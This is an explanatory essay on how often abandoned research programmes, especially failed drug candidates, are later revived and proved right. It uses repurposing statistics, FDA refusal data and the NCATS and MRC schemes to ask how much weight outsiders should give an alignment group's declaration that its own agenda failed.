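# How often abandoned research programmes are revived and proved right, and what that says about alignment groups that declare their own work a failure

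## What counts as abandoned, revived and vindicated

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers or users intend. A group that works on it usually has a research agenda, which consists of a core idea and a series of planned steps. Occasionally a group makes a declaration of failure, a public statement that its own agenda did not work or no longer deserves its main effort. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, made one in December 2020, when its executive director wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that a project begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Outsiders, such as funders or students choosing a topic, then have to decide how much to believe the declaration. The group knows its own work best, but people have given up on good ideas before. A declaration of failure should count for little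 against an idea if ideas dropped by their own champions often turn out right later, and probably for a good deal more if they almost never do. A few fields have kept good enough records to partly answer how often this happens.

### The three terms

A research programme counts as abandoned when the people or body running it stopped it and said, or showed by withdrawing funds, that they no longer expected it to succeed. Stopping alone is not enough, since a team can lose its laboratory to a fire and still believe in the work. Rejection by everybody else is not enough either. In 1982 the materials scientist Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern that the crystallography of the day ruled out. According to the news site Quartz, he spent two years looking for his own mistake, a journal turned his paper down, and his group leader suggested he read a textbook. He kept working on quasicrystals,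 as the materials that produce such patterns are now called, and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011. Because he never abandoned the work, his case has no bearing on how far to trust people who give up on their own.

Withdrawn funding is harder to interpret than a public statement. A company may drop a drug because it failed a trial, or because a merger left it with two drugs for the same disease. Only the first reason is a judgement on the drug. Where the reason was not recorded, a count of abandoned programmes will include some that nobody thought hopeless, and these will tend to make revival look more common than it is.

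It is harder to tell whether a whole field was abandoned than a single programme, because everyone rarely stops at once. Science News recounts that many researchers gave up on gene therapy after high-profile failures in the early 2000s, but others carried on and eventually got past the failures. In particle physics, S-matrix theory dominated in the 1950s and 1960s, then lost ground to the quark model. According to Scientific American's *What Happens When an Entire Generation of Scientists Changes Its Mind*, it turned into string theory rather than vanishing, and the quantum field theorists who displaced it had been at work all along. In cases like these it is safer to ask about a particular group or funder that stopped than about the field.

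A programme counts as revived when work on the same core idea resumed with new money or new people after the abandonment. The time between abandonment and resumption is its dormancy. Deciding whether the core idea is the same takes judgement because, as string theory shows, a later programme may share an earlier one's mathematics but little of its purpose. Rediscovery is different from revival, since people who don't know of earlier work can hardly be resuming it. Inverse's *5 Abandoned Scientific Theories That Turned Out to Be Right* includes a visual pathway in the brain that a University of Washington team believed it had been the first to find, in 2012, until it learned that the neurologist Carl Wernicke had described it in 1881.

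A revived programme counts as vindicated once its idea has passed a test that its field accepts. For a drug, the test is a regulator's approval after clinical trials. For a physical theory, it is usually a measurement that could have contradicted the theory. Renewed respectability is not enough. Inverse, for example, lists dark matter among theories that turned out to be right, but acknowledges in the same entry that nobody has proved it.

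A programme can be vindicated for its original aim or for a different one, so each case needs a label saying which. Viagra began as a treatment for angina, failed at that, and succeeded against erectile dysfunction. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Limits of drug repurposing* (2018) calls this the most famous story of its kind. Viagra's later success shows that the molecule was worth keeping, but it is no evidence that the researchers who gave up on it for angina were mistaken. An alignment agenda could likewise succeed at something else, for example if its mathematics proved useful to economists, without making AI systems any safer.

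### Two rates and their product

Three quantities are easy to confuse. The retry rate is the share of abandoned programmes that anyone tries again. The success rate on retry is the share of retried programmes that are then vindicated. The overall revival rate is the share of all abandoned programmes that are later vindicated, and it follows from the other two:

overall revival rate = retry rate × success rate on retry

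In an invented example, researchers abandon 100 programmes. Over the following decades, someone retries 20 of them, and 2 of those succeed. The retry rate is 20%, and the success rate on retry is 2 in 20, or 10%. The overall revival rate is 20% × 10% = 2%, or 2 successes out of the original 100.

The 10% figure applies to an investor considering a proposal to restart one of these programmes, because somebody has already picked it out of the hundred. Someone who has just read that a group has given up, and wonders whether its idea will ever be proved right, needs the 2% figure. Quoting 10% to that person would overstate the chance by a factor of five. Real data show a similar gap. Cambridge Judge Business School reports that companies tried 16% of failed drug candidates in another use and succeeded with 9% of those, or about 1.4% of all the failed candidates.

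A low overall rate also doesn't show whether few programmes were retried or most retries failed. Suppose researchers retry only 4 of the 100 programmes and 2 succeed. The overall rate is 2%, but half of the retries worked, so one might wonder whether some of the other 96 would work too. If researchers instead retry all 100 and 2 succeed, the overall rate is still 2%, but the people who gave up were nearly always right. The two cases call for opposite attitudes to a declaration of failure.

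Neither rate measures the share of abandoned ideas that were sound, whether or not anyone went back to them. In the first example, nobody retried 80 of the programmes. If those were as good as the 20 that people did retry, another 8 would have succeeded, and the true share of sound ideas is 10%. People who restart old programmes presumably choose the promising ones, in which case the rest are worse and the true share is somewhere between 2% and 10%. It could be higher than 10% if people choose badly, or if retries often fail through bad execution. When a group declares its agenda a failure, this share is what an outsider would most like to know, but the historical record can only put rough limits on it.

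### Which past cases to count

A base rate is calculated from a set of past cases, called the reference class, and the choice of class can decide the answer. Philosophers illustrate this with a rodeo that 1,000 people attended, of whom only 10 paid. The crowd includes 10 Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is both a Scout and a Canadian. The probability that he sneaked in is 99% if we treat him as a member of the crowd, 10% if we treat him as a Scout and about 33% if we treat him as a Canadian. He is the only Canadian Scout there, so no data exist for the class that fits him best. The philosopher Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of this problem arise under all the main interpretations of probability, including those that treat probabilities as frequencies and those that treat them as degrees of belief.

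A failed alignment agenda is in Alfred's position. The best comparison would be with other alignment agendas that their own authors gave up, but these are few and recent. An agenda dropped in 2020 has had under six years to be revived, so the lack of a revival so far is weak evidence, and we have to look to other fields. Failed drug candidates are numerous and have a clear test of success, but they are unlike a theoretical research agenda. Much of what an agenda's authors knew can be lost once they move on to other work, whereas a stored molecule keeps its properties. Physics looks more similar because people there also give up on ideas rather than compounds. Defence research adds big, expensive projects that a sponsor formally ends. For physics and defence, however, the available cases are mostly ones that somebody thought worth writing up, and a rate calculated from them would be close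 to meaningless.

The reason is survivorship bias, the error of judging from cases that people remember because they succeeded. Krakovsky (2004) describes how Jerker Denrell, who studied organisations at Stanford, noticed this bias in business advice. At a seminar he attended, the speaker described serial entrepreneurs as unusually persistent and good at winning support from sceptics. Denrell realised that people also need these traits to fail spectacularly, since a bad project does the most damage when its leader won't quit and keeps persuading others to fund it. Such failures are hard to find afterwards, because firms with losing strategies close or change course and the information about them is lost. Information about research programmes is lost in a similar way when a team stops publishing and its members take other jobs.

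Popular histories of science are full of people who, like Denrell's entrepreneurs, persisted and succeeded. Quartz lists 20 rejected ideas that proved correct and describes a recurring pattern in which an outsider proposes something radical, meets ridicule and persists until the evidence comes in. Researchers who persisted with wrong ideas fit the same pattern, except that the supporting evidence never came. Quartz acknowledges that rejected ideas are far more often wrong than right, but doesn't count the wrong ones. Its list also includes continental drift twice, the second time as plate tectonics, and Rosalind Franklin's work on DNA, although by its own account others sidelined her rather than rejecting an idea of hers. The five cases from Inverse are not examples of abandonment either, because, as the article tells them, the people behind the ideas did not give them up. Mendel's contemporaries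 ignored his genetics, astronomers doubted dark matter, and Chinese scholars worked out the length of the year before the West did.

Neural networks come closer to meeting the definition, and are perhaps the example that people in AI know best. Research on early versions collapsed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set out their limits in 1969, according to Scientific American. The research recovered in the 1980s, faded again in the 1990s, and later led to the successes described in Nobel Prize's *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024). But this is only one case, and we can't calculate a revival rate without a list of the other approaches that AI researchers dropped in the same decades.

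Lists of failed programmes can mislead in the other direction. Scientific American's *Scientific regress*, an opinion piece about research that has gone backwards, covers commercial fusion, supersonic airliners and the colonisation of space. It also remarks in passing that gene therapy "has been a big bust", though gene therapy later recovered. The author picked these examples because they had disappointed, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate, just as a list of triumphs can't be used to estimate a success rate.

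### Five questions for each case

Selected cases can show how revivals happen, though not how often. Asking the same questions about each case makes them easier to compare.

1. Who declared the programme dead? The people running it, their funder, a rival and a journalist have different information and different reasons to speak. Gene therapy had verdicts both from researchers who left the field and from a commentator outside it. For judging an alignment group's statement about itself, the closest parallels are programmes whose own leaders called a halt.

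2. For what stated reason? A proof that the core idea cannot work is a much heavier reason than a shortage of money or a missing piece of the explanation. Geologists dismissed Alfred Wegener's continental drift, which he proposed in 1912, largely because he could not say what moved the continents. That objection left his evidence from fossils and coastlines standing, and later work could repair the gap.

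3. What changed before the revival? By the time botanists returned to Mendel's results in 1900, biologists knew about chromosomes, which gave his units of inheritance somewhere to be. Where a revival depended on a new instrument or discovery of this kind, the people who gave up earlier may have judged correctly with what they had. Where nothing changed except the people, it looks more as if the first team made a mistake.

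4. How long did the dormancy last? An idea that comes back after fifty years was right, but that is little comfort to anyone who needed it within ten. Long dormancies also distort the counts, because recently abandoned programmes have not had their chance yet and will look deader than they are.

5. How complete was the vindication, and for which aim? Freud is on the Quartz list because experimental psychology has confirmed that much mental processing happens outside awareness. The same entry grants that research has not borne out the specific mechanisms he proposed, such as repression and the Oedipus complex. Whether that counts as one success or as half of one depends on how broadly one states the core idea, and a sufficiently broad statement can rescue almost anything. The fair comparison is with what the programme's authors claimed at the time they stopped.

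## Counts of failed drug candidates that later succeeded

Drug companies leave better records of their failures than most researchers do. They need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a medicine in the United States, and a 2007 law requires them to register their clinical trials in a public database. Researchers can therefore trace what happened to every drug that entered trials, not just the ones people remember.

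### The odds for a new drug

Trials in people come in three phases. Phase 1 tests mainly whether a drug is safe. Phase 2 tests whether it works against a particular disease, which the industry calls an indication. Phase 3 tests it in larger groups of patients and against existing treatments. If the results are good enough, the company applies for approval. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) used records from 2000 to 2015 and found that 13.8% of industry programmes that began phase 1 ended in approval. The rate ranged from 3.4% for cancer drugs to 33.4% for vaccines against infectious diseases. A programme here means one drug for one indication, so a drug tested against three cancers counts three times.

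Newer industry figures are mostly lower than Wong and colleagues' 13.8%. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, puts the chance of approval at 6.7% for 2014 to 2023, after 10.4%, 9.6% and 7.9% in earlier versions of the analysis. He multiplies the pass rates for each stage: 47.3% for phase 1, 28.0% for phase 2, 55.0% for phase 3 and 91.8% for the regulator's review. Much of the gap may come from this method, because Wong and colleagues got only 6.9% when they multiplied stage rates in their own data. They prefer to follow each programme from start to finish, and they assume that a drug passed phase 2 if the database shows phases 1 and 3 but no phase 2. The decline is also uncertain, because IQVIA's *Global Biopharma R&D Boasts Increased Funding, Productivity and Product Launches in 2023* gives a composite rate of 10.8% for 2023, the highest since 2018,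 and IQVIA (2026) describes industry-wide rates as holding steady.

The rate per molecule is higher, since a molecule needs to succeed in only one indication. *Lemons, or Squeezed for Resources?* (Neuberger, Oraiopoulos and Drakeman, 2017) covers 830 drugs that 170 biotechnology firms took into trials between 1980 and 2012. It counts a drug as a success if it won approval for any indication, and leaves out drugs still in trials. Of the drugs that firms developed themselves, 21% went from phase 1 to approval.

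None of these baselines shows how often a failed drug is revived. Companies often let a programme lapse without announcing it, so Wong and colleagues treat a programme as terminated if nothing followed its last trial and that trial ended long enough before the end of the data. The waiting period is 360 days after phase 1, 540 after phase 2 and 900 after phase 3. This method would count a drug that lay idle for five years and then moved to the next phase as an ordinary success. Counting revivals requires identifying the failed drugs first and then tracking what happens to them.

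### Failed molecules in new uses

In *Renovation as innovation* (2018), Neuberger, Oraiopoulos and Drakeman studied 834 molecules that entered trials between 1980 and 2012 to see what happened when companies tried them in a second use, a practice called repurposing. The table gives the rates that Cambridge Judge Business School reports for the study, and the last column gives the two rates multiplied together. A therapeutic area is a broad group of diseases, such as cancer.

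| Molecules and second use | Share that companies tried | Success rate among those tried | Share of all such molecules that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved drugs, same therapeutic area | 31% | 67% | 21% |
| Approved drugs, different area | 18% | 33% | 5.9% |
| Failed drugs, any other indication | 16% | 9% | 1.4% |
| Failed drugs, different area | 10% | 9% | 0.9% |

The third row contains the overall revival rate of 1.4% given earlier, which is about one failed drug in 70. The successes include two of the best-selling drugs in the world, infliximab and etanercept, which failed against sepsis and later won approval for rheumatoid arthritis. (The School also reports that most retries stayed in the same therapeutic area. That can be squared with the 10% in the last row only if companies tried some molecules in both.)

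The percentages represent small numbers of molecules. If about 22% of the 834 molecules succeeded at first, as in the same researchers' 2017 data, then roughly 650 failed, companies retried about 104 of them, and about 9 of those succeeded. These estimates imply that about 17 of the 834 molecules, or 2.0%, reached the market in a new therapeutic area, which fits the study's figure of just under 2%. With only about nine successes, luck affects the rate a good deal, and a standard 95% confidence interval for 9 in 650 runs from about 0.7% to 2.6%.

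A drug that has failed against one disease seems less likely to work against others. When companies tried approved drugs in a different therapeutic area, they worked 33% of the time, compared with 9% for failed drugs. Some of that difference must come from safety, because approved drugs are already known to be tolerable to patients, and some may come from money, because sales of an approved drug can fund further trials.

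Advocates of repurposing have claimed success rates of 30% to 75%, but the Cambridge researchers found no data to support them. The advocates may have had approved drugs in mind, since the study's own rates for those, 33% and 67%, fall inside that range. Or they may have confused the share of approved drugs that were repurposed with the share of repurposing attempts that succeed. Krishnamurthy, Grimshaw and colleagues (2022), in *Drug repurposing*, cite reports that 30% to 40% of the medicines the FDA approved between 2007 and 2009 were repurposed in some sense. The share could be that high even if very few attempts succeeded, provided companies made enough of them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also found that reviews disagree, with some putting the success rate of repurposing at about 30% and others concluding that repurposed drugs do no better than new ones. In cancer, *Old drugs, new challenges*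 counts 898 trials of 182 repurposed drugs by August 2024 and judges the results below expectations.

The 16% retry rate is harder to interpret than the 9%, because companies may leave a failed drug alone when they see no profit in it as well as when they see no promise. *Missing Markets for Innovation* (2026), from ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington, argues that firms invest too little in new uses where competitors can easily copy the result. In the literature that Krishnamurthy and colleagues reviewed for obstacles to repurposing, 42 articles mention a lack of resources, 26 disputes over intellectual property and 20 poor access to trial data, while only 13 mention doubts about whether repurposing is worthwhile.

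So some of the 84% that nobody retried would probably have worked. By the same reasoning used in the invented example of 100 programmes, the share of failed drugs with a workable second use probably lies between 1.4% and 9%, or higher if companies chose which drugs to retry by patent life and market size rather than medical promise.

### Drugs that came back for their original use

A drug that succeeds in another indication is vindicated for a different aim, so drugs revived for their first use need a separate count. The closest is in *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014), which covers every new therapeutic drug for which a company first applied to the FDA between October 2000 and September 2012, except biological products and applications that companies withdrew before a decision. The FDA approved 151 of the 302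 drugs at the first attempt and refused the other 151. By June 2013, companies had resubmitted 87 of the refused drugs for the same indication, and 71 of those had won approval.

That gives a retry rate of 58%, a success rate on retry of 82% and an overall rate of 47%, more than thirty times the Cambridge figure. But the companies had not abandoned these drugs when the FDA refused them. A company that applies for approval has usually just paid for large phase 3 trials and still believes in the drug. Refusal is also common. RAPS's *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters* cites an analysis in which 37% of drugs and biological products received a refusal letter in the FDA's 2018–2022 review cycle. Often the FDA is asking for better evidence. Sacks and colleagues found that uncertainty about the right dose contributed to 24 of the 151 refusals, and that 20 drugs had trials that measured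 the wrong outcome. A company can fix these problems with another trial.

The 64 drugs that companies had not resubmitted by the cut-off are the closest in this sample to abandoned drugs. By definition, none of them had won approval, because a refused drug can't win approval unless somebody applies again.

The study's reasons for failure are more useful than its overall rate. Efficacy problems, meaning that the company had not shown a sufficient benefit, affected 76.3% of the 80 drugs that never won approval and 39.4% of the 71 that won approval later. Safety problems were about equally common in both groups, at 53.8% and 52.1%. The same data can be arranged by the problem in the first application. Sacks and colleagues give the percentages for efficacy alone and safety alone, and the other two rows follow by subtraction.

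| Problem in the first application | Drugs refused | Later approved |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy only | 48 | 15 (31%) |
| Efficacy and safety | 41 | 13 (32%) |
| Safety only | 39 | 24 (62%) |
| Neither (manufacturing or labelling) | 23 | 19 (83%) |

A safety problem made no visible difference to the chances of approval for a drug that already had an efficacy problem. Sacks and colleagues point out that a company can often manage a safety risk with warnings on the label and monitoring of patients. But in 11 cases more patients had died on the new drug than on the comparison treatment, and none of these drugs won approval during the study. Warnings and monitoring usually can't help a drug that doesn't do what its makers hoped. FDA staff assigned the reasons by consensus, so the classification is somewhat subjective, but the difference for efficacy is too large to be due to chance.

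The best comparison for a group that declares its own work a failure would be the share of drugs that companies dropped as ineffective but that later succeeded at their original purpose. In the FDA sample, about 31% of the drugs with an efficacy problem later succeeded, but those drugs had reached the last stage of development and their companies still wanted to sell them. The share would presumably be much lower for drugs whose makers had lost faith in them.

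Other counts of refused drugs that later won approval vary with the sample. *CRLs meant delay, not death, for at least 18 drugs* (Carey, 2018) reports that more than a third of the drugs refused in 2016 had full approval by December 2018. (A CRL, or complete response letter, is the FDA's name for a refusal.) *Insights from FDA complete response letters*, by the consultancy RSM, reports a much higher share. Of 300 products with published letters, 219 (73%) had gone on to win approval. But the FDA began its releases with letters for products it had since approved, as Citeline's *Complete Response Letters* explains, so RSM's sample will contain too many successes because of survivorship bias.

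### Drugs that lost a partner

Small companies often license a drug to a larger one, which pays for trials in return for a share of the sales. If the larger company stops paying, perhaps because it no longer believes in the drug, the original owner may carry on. *Deal Terminations Not The End Of The Road For Licensed Drugs*, from the trade publication In Vivo, examined nine years of deals. About half of the drugs stayed in development after the deal ended, nearly two-thirds of those advanced by at least one phase, and about 14% of all the drugs from ended deals won approval. Some of the approvals were in countries that the deal had never covered, so the 14% figure overstates how often abandoned drugs recovered.

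The 14% is close to the 13.8% baseline, but this doesn't show that losing a partner is harmless, because the baseline starts at phase 1 and a licensed drug may already have passed one or two phases when the partner leaves. In Wong and colleagues' data, a programme that has reached phase 2 has a 35.1% chance of approval. If many of the drugs in ended deals had got that far, 14% is a steep drop.

How much the departure should count depends on how much the partner knew. Neuberger and colleagues tested whether owners use their knowledge to license out weaker drugs and keep the good ones, and found no sign of it. Drugs that firms had licensed in during phase 1 succeeded 23% of the time, against 21% for drugs developed in-house, and the rates from phase 2 were 29% and 30%. The researchers suggest that the FDA's demands for data let a careful buyer learn roughly as much as the seller knows. An outsider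 can therefore check an insider's opinion of a drug against trial records, which is one reason to be cautious about applying these rates to fields where most of what is known is unwritten.

### Why companies shelve drugs

Krishnamurthy and colleagues searched the literature up to April 2020 and found 76 articles that discuss why companies shelve promising drugs. Poor efficacy came up in 59 of them, business strategy in 35, safety in 28 and trial design in 12. These are counts of articles, many of them news stories or opinion pieces, and one article can give several reasons, so they don't show what share of drugs were shelved for each reason.

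*Failure of investigational drugs in late-stage clinical development* (2016) followed 640 new drugs in late-stage trials, of which 344 failed. Inadequate efficacy accounted for 57% of the failures, safety for 17% and commercial reasons for 22%. In both sources, inadequate efficacy is the most common reason for failure, but companies dropped a substantial minority of the drugs for reasons unrelated to whether they worked.

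Companies dropped some drugs for business reasons, such as a small market, a decision to concentrate on other diseases, or a merger. Krishnamurthy and colleagues report that Pfizer cut nearly 20% of its development pipeline after it bought Wyeth in 2009, including an anxiety drug that would have competed with products the merged company already sold. If drugs dropped for business reasons are better than the average failure, the revival rate for drugs dropped because they didn't work is probably below 1.4%.

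Poor trial design has the opposite effect, because it can make a good drug look ineffective. A trial may use the wrong dose or enrol the wrong patients. In some conditions, such as irritable bowel syndrome and mild depression, up to half of the patients on a placebo improve, which leaves little room for a drug to show a benefit. Managers also make mistakes. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that if a company continues with a bad drug, a later trial or the regulator will probably catch the mistake, but if it stops a good one, nobody may ever find out. The industry's decisions to stop will therefore look nearly flawless, whether or not they were good.

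Outsiders often can't tell why a company stopped developing a drug. *Computational integration and meta-analysis of abandoned cardio-(vascular/renal/metabolic) therapeutics discontinued during clinical trials* lists 92 discontinued drugs for heart, kidney and metabolic disease. For 52 of them, the companies reported no reason. Late-stage failures are not much better documented. Journals published the main trial results for only 138 of the 344 failed drugs in the 2016 study. Anyone who wanted to retry one of the others would have to persuade the company to share its unpublished results.

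### Failures too recent to count

All of these estimates suffer to some degree from right-censoring, which happens when a count stops before some of the outcomes are in.

Suppose companies drop 100 drugs at the start of each of 2000, 2010 and 2020. Six drugs in each group will eventually succeed: two after 5 years, two after 12 and two after 20. Someone who counts at the end of 2022 will find all six successes from the 2000 group, four from the 2010 group and none from the 2020 group. That makes 10 in 300, or 3.3%, although the true rate is 6%. Counting only the 2000 group would give the right rate, but it would discard two-thirds of the data and rely on the oldest cases.

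The FDA sample shows the same problem over a shorter period. Among refused drugs that were later approved, the median time from refusal to approval was 435 days, and the longest was 2,374 days, or six and a half years. A drug first submitted in September 2012 had only nine months to be refused, corrected and approved before the study closed, so some of the 80 "never approved" drugs may have been approved since. More recent refusals are even harder to judge. The FDA sent refusal letters for 18 novel drugs in 2025. If the median time to approval is the same for these drugs, fewer than half of those that eventually succeed would be approved within a year of refusal.

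In the Cambridge cohort, a molecule that entered trials in 2012 had at most six years before publication to fail and then be approved for a new use. Most drugs take longer than that to be approved for even one use. The 1.4% therefore probably understates the lifetime rate, but even if late successes doubled it, it would still be under 3%.

The table below compares the estimates. The rates differ widely, mainly because different people judged whether the drugs had failed. A regulator that asks for another trial has not reached the same conclusion as a company that stops funding one.

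| Estimate | Denominator | Kind of verdict | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.8% approved (Wong and colleagues); 6.7% in newer data (Chancellor) | Programmes entering phase 1 | None yet: this is the baseline for a first attempt | Missing trial records, which the two methods treat differently |
| About 1.4% approved for another indication (Cambridge Judge Business School) | Initial failures among 834 molecules that entered trials in 1980–2012 | The drug failed in its first indication | Too low as a lifetime rate, because late successes are missing; excludes revival for the original use |
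| About 14% approved (In Vivo) | Drugs from licensing deals that ended, over nine years | One partner withdrew, and the owner may still believe | Too high, because some approvals were in countries outside the deal |
| 47% approved, 71 of 151 (Sacks and colleagues) | New drugs that the FDA refused at first application, 2000–2012 | A regulator refused, and most companies still believed | Far too high as a guide to abandoned drugs, because the sample had reached the final stage |
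| 73% approved, 219 of 300 (RSM) | Products with published FDA refusal letters | A regulator refused | Too high, because the FDA first released letters for products it later approved |

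## Organised attempts to revive shelved drugs

Most shelved drugs are revived only if somebody happens to take an interest in them, so a low count of revivals may just mean that few people looked. Some public funders have looked deliberately, by persuading companies to list drugs they aren't using, inviting outside researchers to propose new uses, and paying for the trials. The funders choose projects before anyone knows the results, so the failures stay in the record, and the outcomes give a fairly direct measure of how often shelved drugs succeed when they are tried again.

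### How the American scheme worked

In May 2012 the National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences (NCATS), part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), launched a scheme to revive shelved drugs. Wegner, Mount and Colvis (2022) describe its first ten years in *A public–private collaboration model for clinical innovation*. All three are insiders, two from NCATS and one retired from AstraZeneca, which supplied drugs for the scheme.

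A company first posted a short description of each drug it was willing to share. The drug needed a known mechanism and a completed phase 1 trial, and the company had to supply it free, with a matching placebo. Researchers replied with a five-page proposal for a new use. NCATS put the best applicants in touch with the company, which showed them its confidential data, and the two sides decided together whether to apply for full funding. Standard contracts cut the legal negotiations, which can take a year or more, to three or four months. Projects that first needed animal tests for the new disease received money for trials only if the results met targets set in advance.

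NIH announced the first awards in June 2013, giving $12.7 million to nine academic groups working on eight disease areas, including Alzheimer's disease, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and schizophrenia (NIH, 2013). According to GEN's *NCATS Awards $12.7M for Nine Drug Repurposing Projects*, companies had offered 58 compounds and 160 applicants had competed. The nine projects used only seven of the compounds, or 12% of those offered.

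Companies had already screened their drugs before offering them. Wegner and colleagues describe a team at one large company that reviewed more than 450 compounds once nominated for clinical development and found only 22 suitable for the scheme. The rest lacked good enough evidence that the drug reached the right tissue, acted on its target and had a margin of safety. Selection by both the companies and the reviewers should have left projects with better prospects than the average shelved drug. But companies were reluctant to share drugs in phase 3, their most valuable ones, in case a new trial found something that delayed approval. The sample also includes some drugs that had not been abandoned, because NCATS allowed companies to offer drugs they were still developing.

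### What happened to the projects

NCATS held further rounds after the first, and by 2022 it had supported 16 projects. Four ended before reaching patients because the drug did not work in an animal model. Eleven went into clinical trials. By March 2022, eight of those trials had finished, two were still running, and researchers had stopped one early because of a safety problem with another drug that patients were taking alongside the study drug. Wegner and colleagues do not explain what happened to the remaining project.

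They present six projects as individual successes:

| Drug and company | New use | What Wegner and colleagues count as the achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Saracatinib (AstraZeneca) | Alzheimer's disease | Long-term safety data, and a brain scan that would allow smaller and shorter trials |
| LY500307 (Eli Lilly) | Schizophrenia | Only 3% of patients dropped out, against a typical 20–40% |
| ZD5054 (AstraZeneca) | Peripheral artery disease | A scan of blood flow in the calf, more objective than the usual walking test |
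| PF-03463275 (Pfizer) | Cognitive problems in schizophrenia | Signs of greater neuroplasticity in patients, though a test in healthy volunteers found no sign of the expected effect on brain receptors |
| SAR114137 (Sanofi) | Chagas disease, a parasitic infection | The drug failed, as did a similar one from Janssen, but Janssen then opened thousands of other compounds to the researcher |
| Ataciguat (Sanofi) | Calcium build-up in the aortic valve | Another company took a licence in order to run a phase 3 trial |

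Most of these are achievements in running trials or building relationships. For example, AstraZeneca had developed saracatinib for cancer and so had never studied its long-term effects in people. The Alzheimer's project did, which allowed researchers to try the drug in other chronic diseases, including pulmonary fibrosis in an NIH-funded project that began in 2018. But the Alzheimer's team had trouble getting the desired dose into the brain, and Wegner and colleagues do not claim that the drug helped anyone with Alzheimer's.

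Wegner and colleagues say that the phase 2 trials support two possible treatments, ataciguat for the aortic valve and Pfizer's drug for cognition in schizophrenia. Two of eight finished trials is 25%, close to the 28.0% of new drugs that pass phase 2 in Chancellor's figures. The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, since a drug can look promising without anyone paying for the next trial. Still, the comparison fits Wegner and colleagues' conclusion that the scheme "did not demonstrate improved success rates" in phase 2.

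Ataciguat has moved more slowly than expected. In 2025 its current developer reported favourable results from a phase 2 trial with 23 patients, 12 on the drug and 11 on placebo. Kardigan (2025) described the next trial as phase 3, but Kardigan (2026) called the same trial phase 2b and said a phase 3 trial was still to be designed. The phase 2b trial has enrolled 156 patients, and its main results are due in the second half of 2027. The company has also lengthened the trial, because patients' calcium levels varied so much that it needed more time to detect a difference.

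### What zero approvals can rule out

The director of NCATS reviewed the scheme in DIA Global Forum's *Repurposing Challenges*, written after a December 2019 workshop. He knew of no project that had led to the approval of a new drug or a new use. Wegner and colleagues report no approvals in 2022 either.

Zero successes in a small sample doesn't mean that the success rate is zero. Suppose that every project has the same chance *p* of leading to an approval, and that the projects succeed or fail independently. The probability that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability exactly 5%. With any higher success rate, a run of *n* failures would happen less than one time in twenty. Solving for *p* gives

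upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The upper bound is 28% for the nine projects of the first round and 17% for all 16, but the 17% counts unfinished work as failure. Leaving out ataciguat, the two projects still running in 2022 and the one with no recorded outcome gives no successes in 12 projects, and an upper bound of 22%. This is still slightly too low, because some of the first nine projects shared a compound, and a compound that has trouble reaching its target in one project may well have the same trouble in another.

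An upper bound of 22% is easily consistent with the 9% success rate that the Cambridge researchers found for failed drugs in new uses. If the true rate is 9%, 12 projects in a row would all fail about 32% of the time (0.91^12). It would take 32 straight failures to bring the bound below 9%. The result is much less consistent with the success rates of 30% to 75% that some advocates of repurposing have claimed. At 30%, the chance of 12 straight failures is only 1.4%. The NCATS record is therefore good evidence against those claims, but it is too short to distinguish a success rate of 2% from one of 15%.

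### Data, time and money

NCATS had started with the idea that mainly scientific obstacles kept repurposed drugs from reaching patients, and that more data would overcome them. The director now considered that idea "incorrect, or at best incomplete". He also had in mind a second programme, a library of every small-molecule drug ever approved in the world's major markets. Researchers had screened it in more than 200 tests for different diseases and put the results in a public database. None of the compounds they flagged had been approved for the new use, and most never got beyond the first report or an animal study.

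The other obstacles he lists include manufacturing to the required standard, paying for trials, and producing the evidence that regulators, insurers and doctors demand. He is thinking mainly of off-patent drugs, which any manufacturer can sell cheaply, so nobody earns back the cost of a large trial. That explanation fits the library better than the scheme with the companies, where many drugs still had patents and the government was paying for the early trials. But a phase 2 result doesn't get a drug approved. Somebody has to pay for phase 3, and at that point the researchers in the company scheme were in much the same position as everyone else.

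The main objection to reading much into the zero is that NCATS allowed too little time and money. Projects in the first round got between $500,000 and about $3 million over two years, according to GEN. Wegner and colleagues put the cost across the whole programme at $1.2 million to $11.3 million per project, for two to three years of work. They call the timelines "very aggressive" and say that whether a trial reached completion depended on factors such as recruiting and keeping patients and having an experienced team. Even a drug that succeeded in phase 2 in 2016 might not have had approval by the end of 2019.

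The objection is fair about approvals, but it does less to explain why so few drugs were on their way to approval. Four projects stopped after animal tests because the drug didn't work, and more money for patient trials would not have changed that. Wegner and colleagues report a phase 3 backer for only one of the eight projects that finished their trials. Some of the other seven may have been good drugs that nobody wanted to pay for, but if so, a company with the trial data had turned each of them down.

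Such schemes had attracted more enthusiasm than their results justified. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that partnerships between companies, universities and others were the most widely discussed way of promoting drug repurposing, with 38 articles covering them and 23 mentioning the NCATS programme.

### The British scheme

The Medical Research Council (MRC), which funds medical research for the British government, began a similar arrangement with AstraZeneca in 2011 and later widened it to seven companies. Pfizer's *Medical Research Council Collaboration* describes a "virtual library" of compounds that had stalled in early testing, often because they weren't effective enough against the original disease. The MRC invited applications in 2014, 2016 and 2018, and the last call offered 24 compounds from four companies. Some compounds had never been tested in humans, so the British projects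 started, on average, further from the market than the American ones.

Pfizer mentions that the University of Oxford chose one of its compounds for a study of possible antidepressants, but gives no total of projects and no trial results. Pfizer would probably have mentioned an approval, so the omission is mild evidence that there hadn't been one when it wrote. Without a count of projects, the British scheme can't be added to the 12 American projects in the calculation above. The same is true of several smaller efforts that Krishnamurthy and colleagues list, such as AstraZeneca's partnership with a research programme in Taiwan and Pfizer's SpringWorks.

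### Repurposing by rare-disease non-profits

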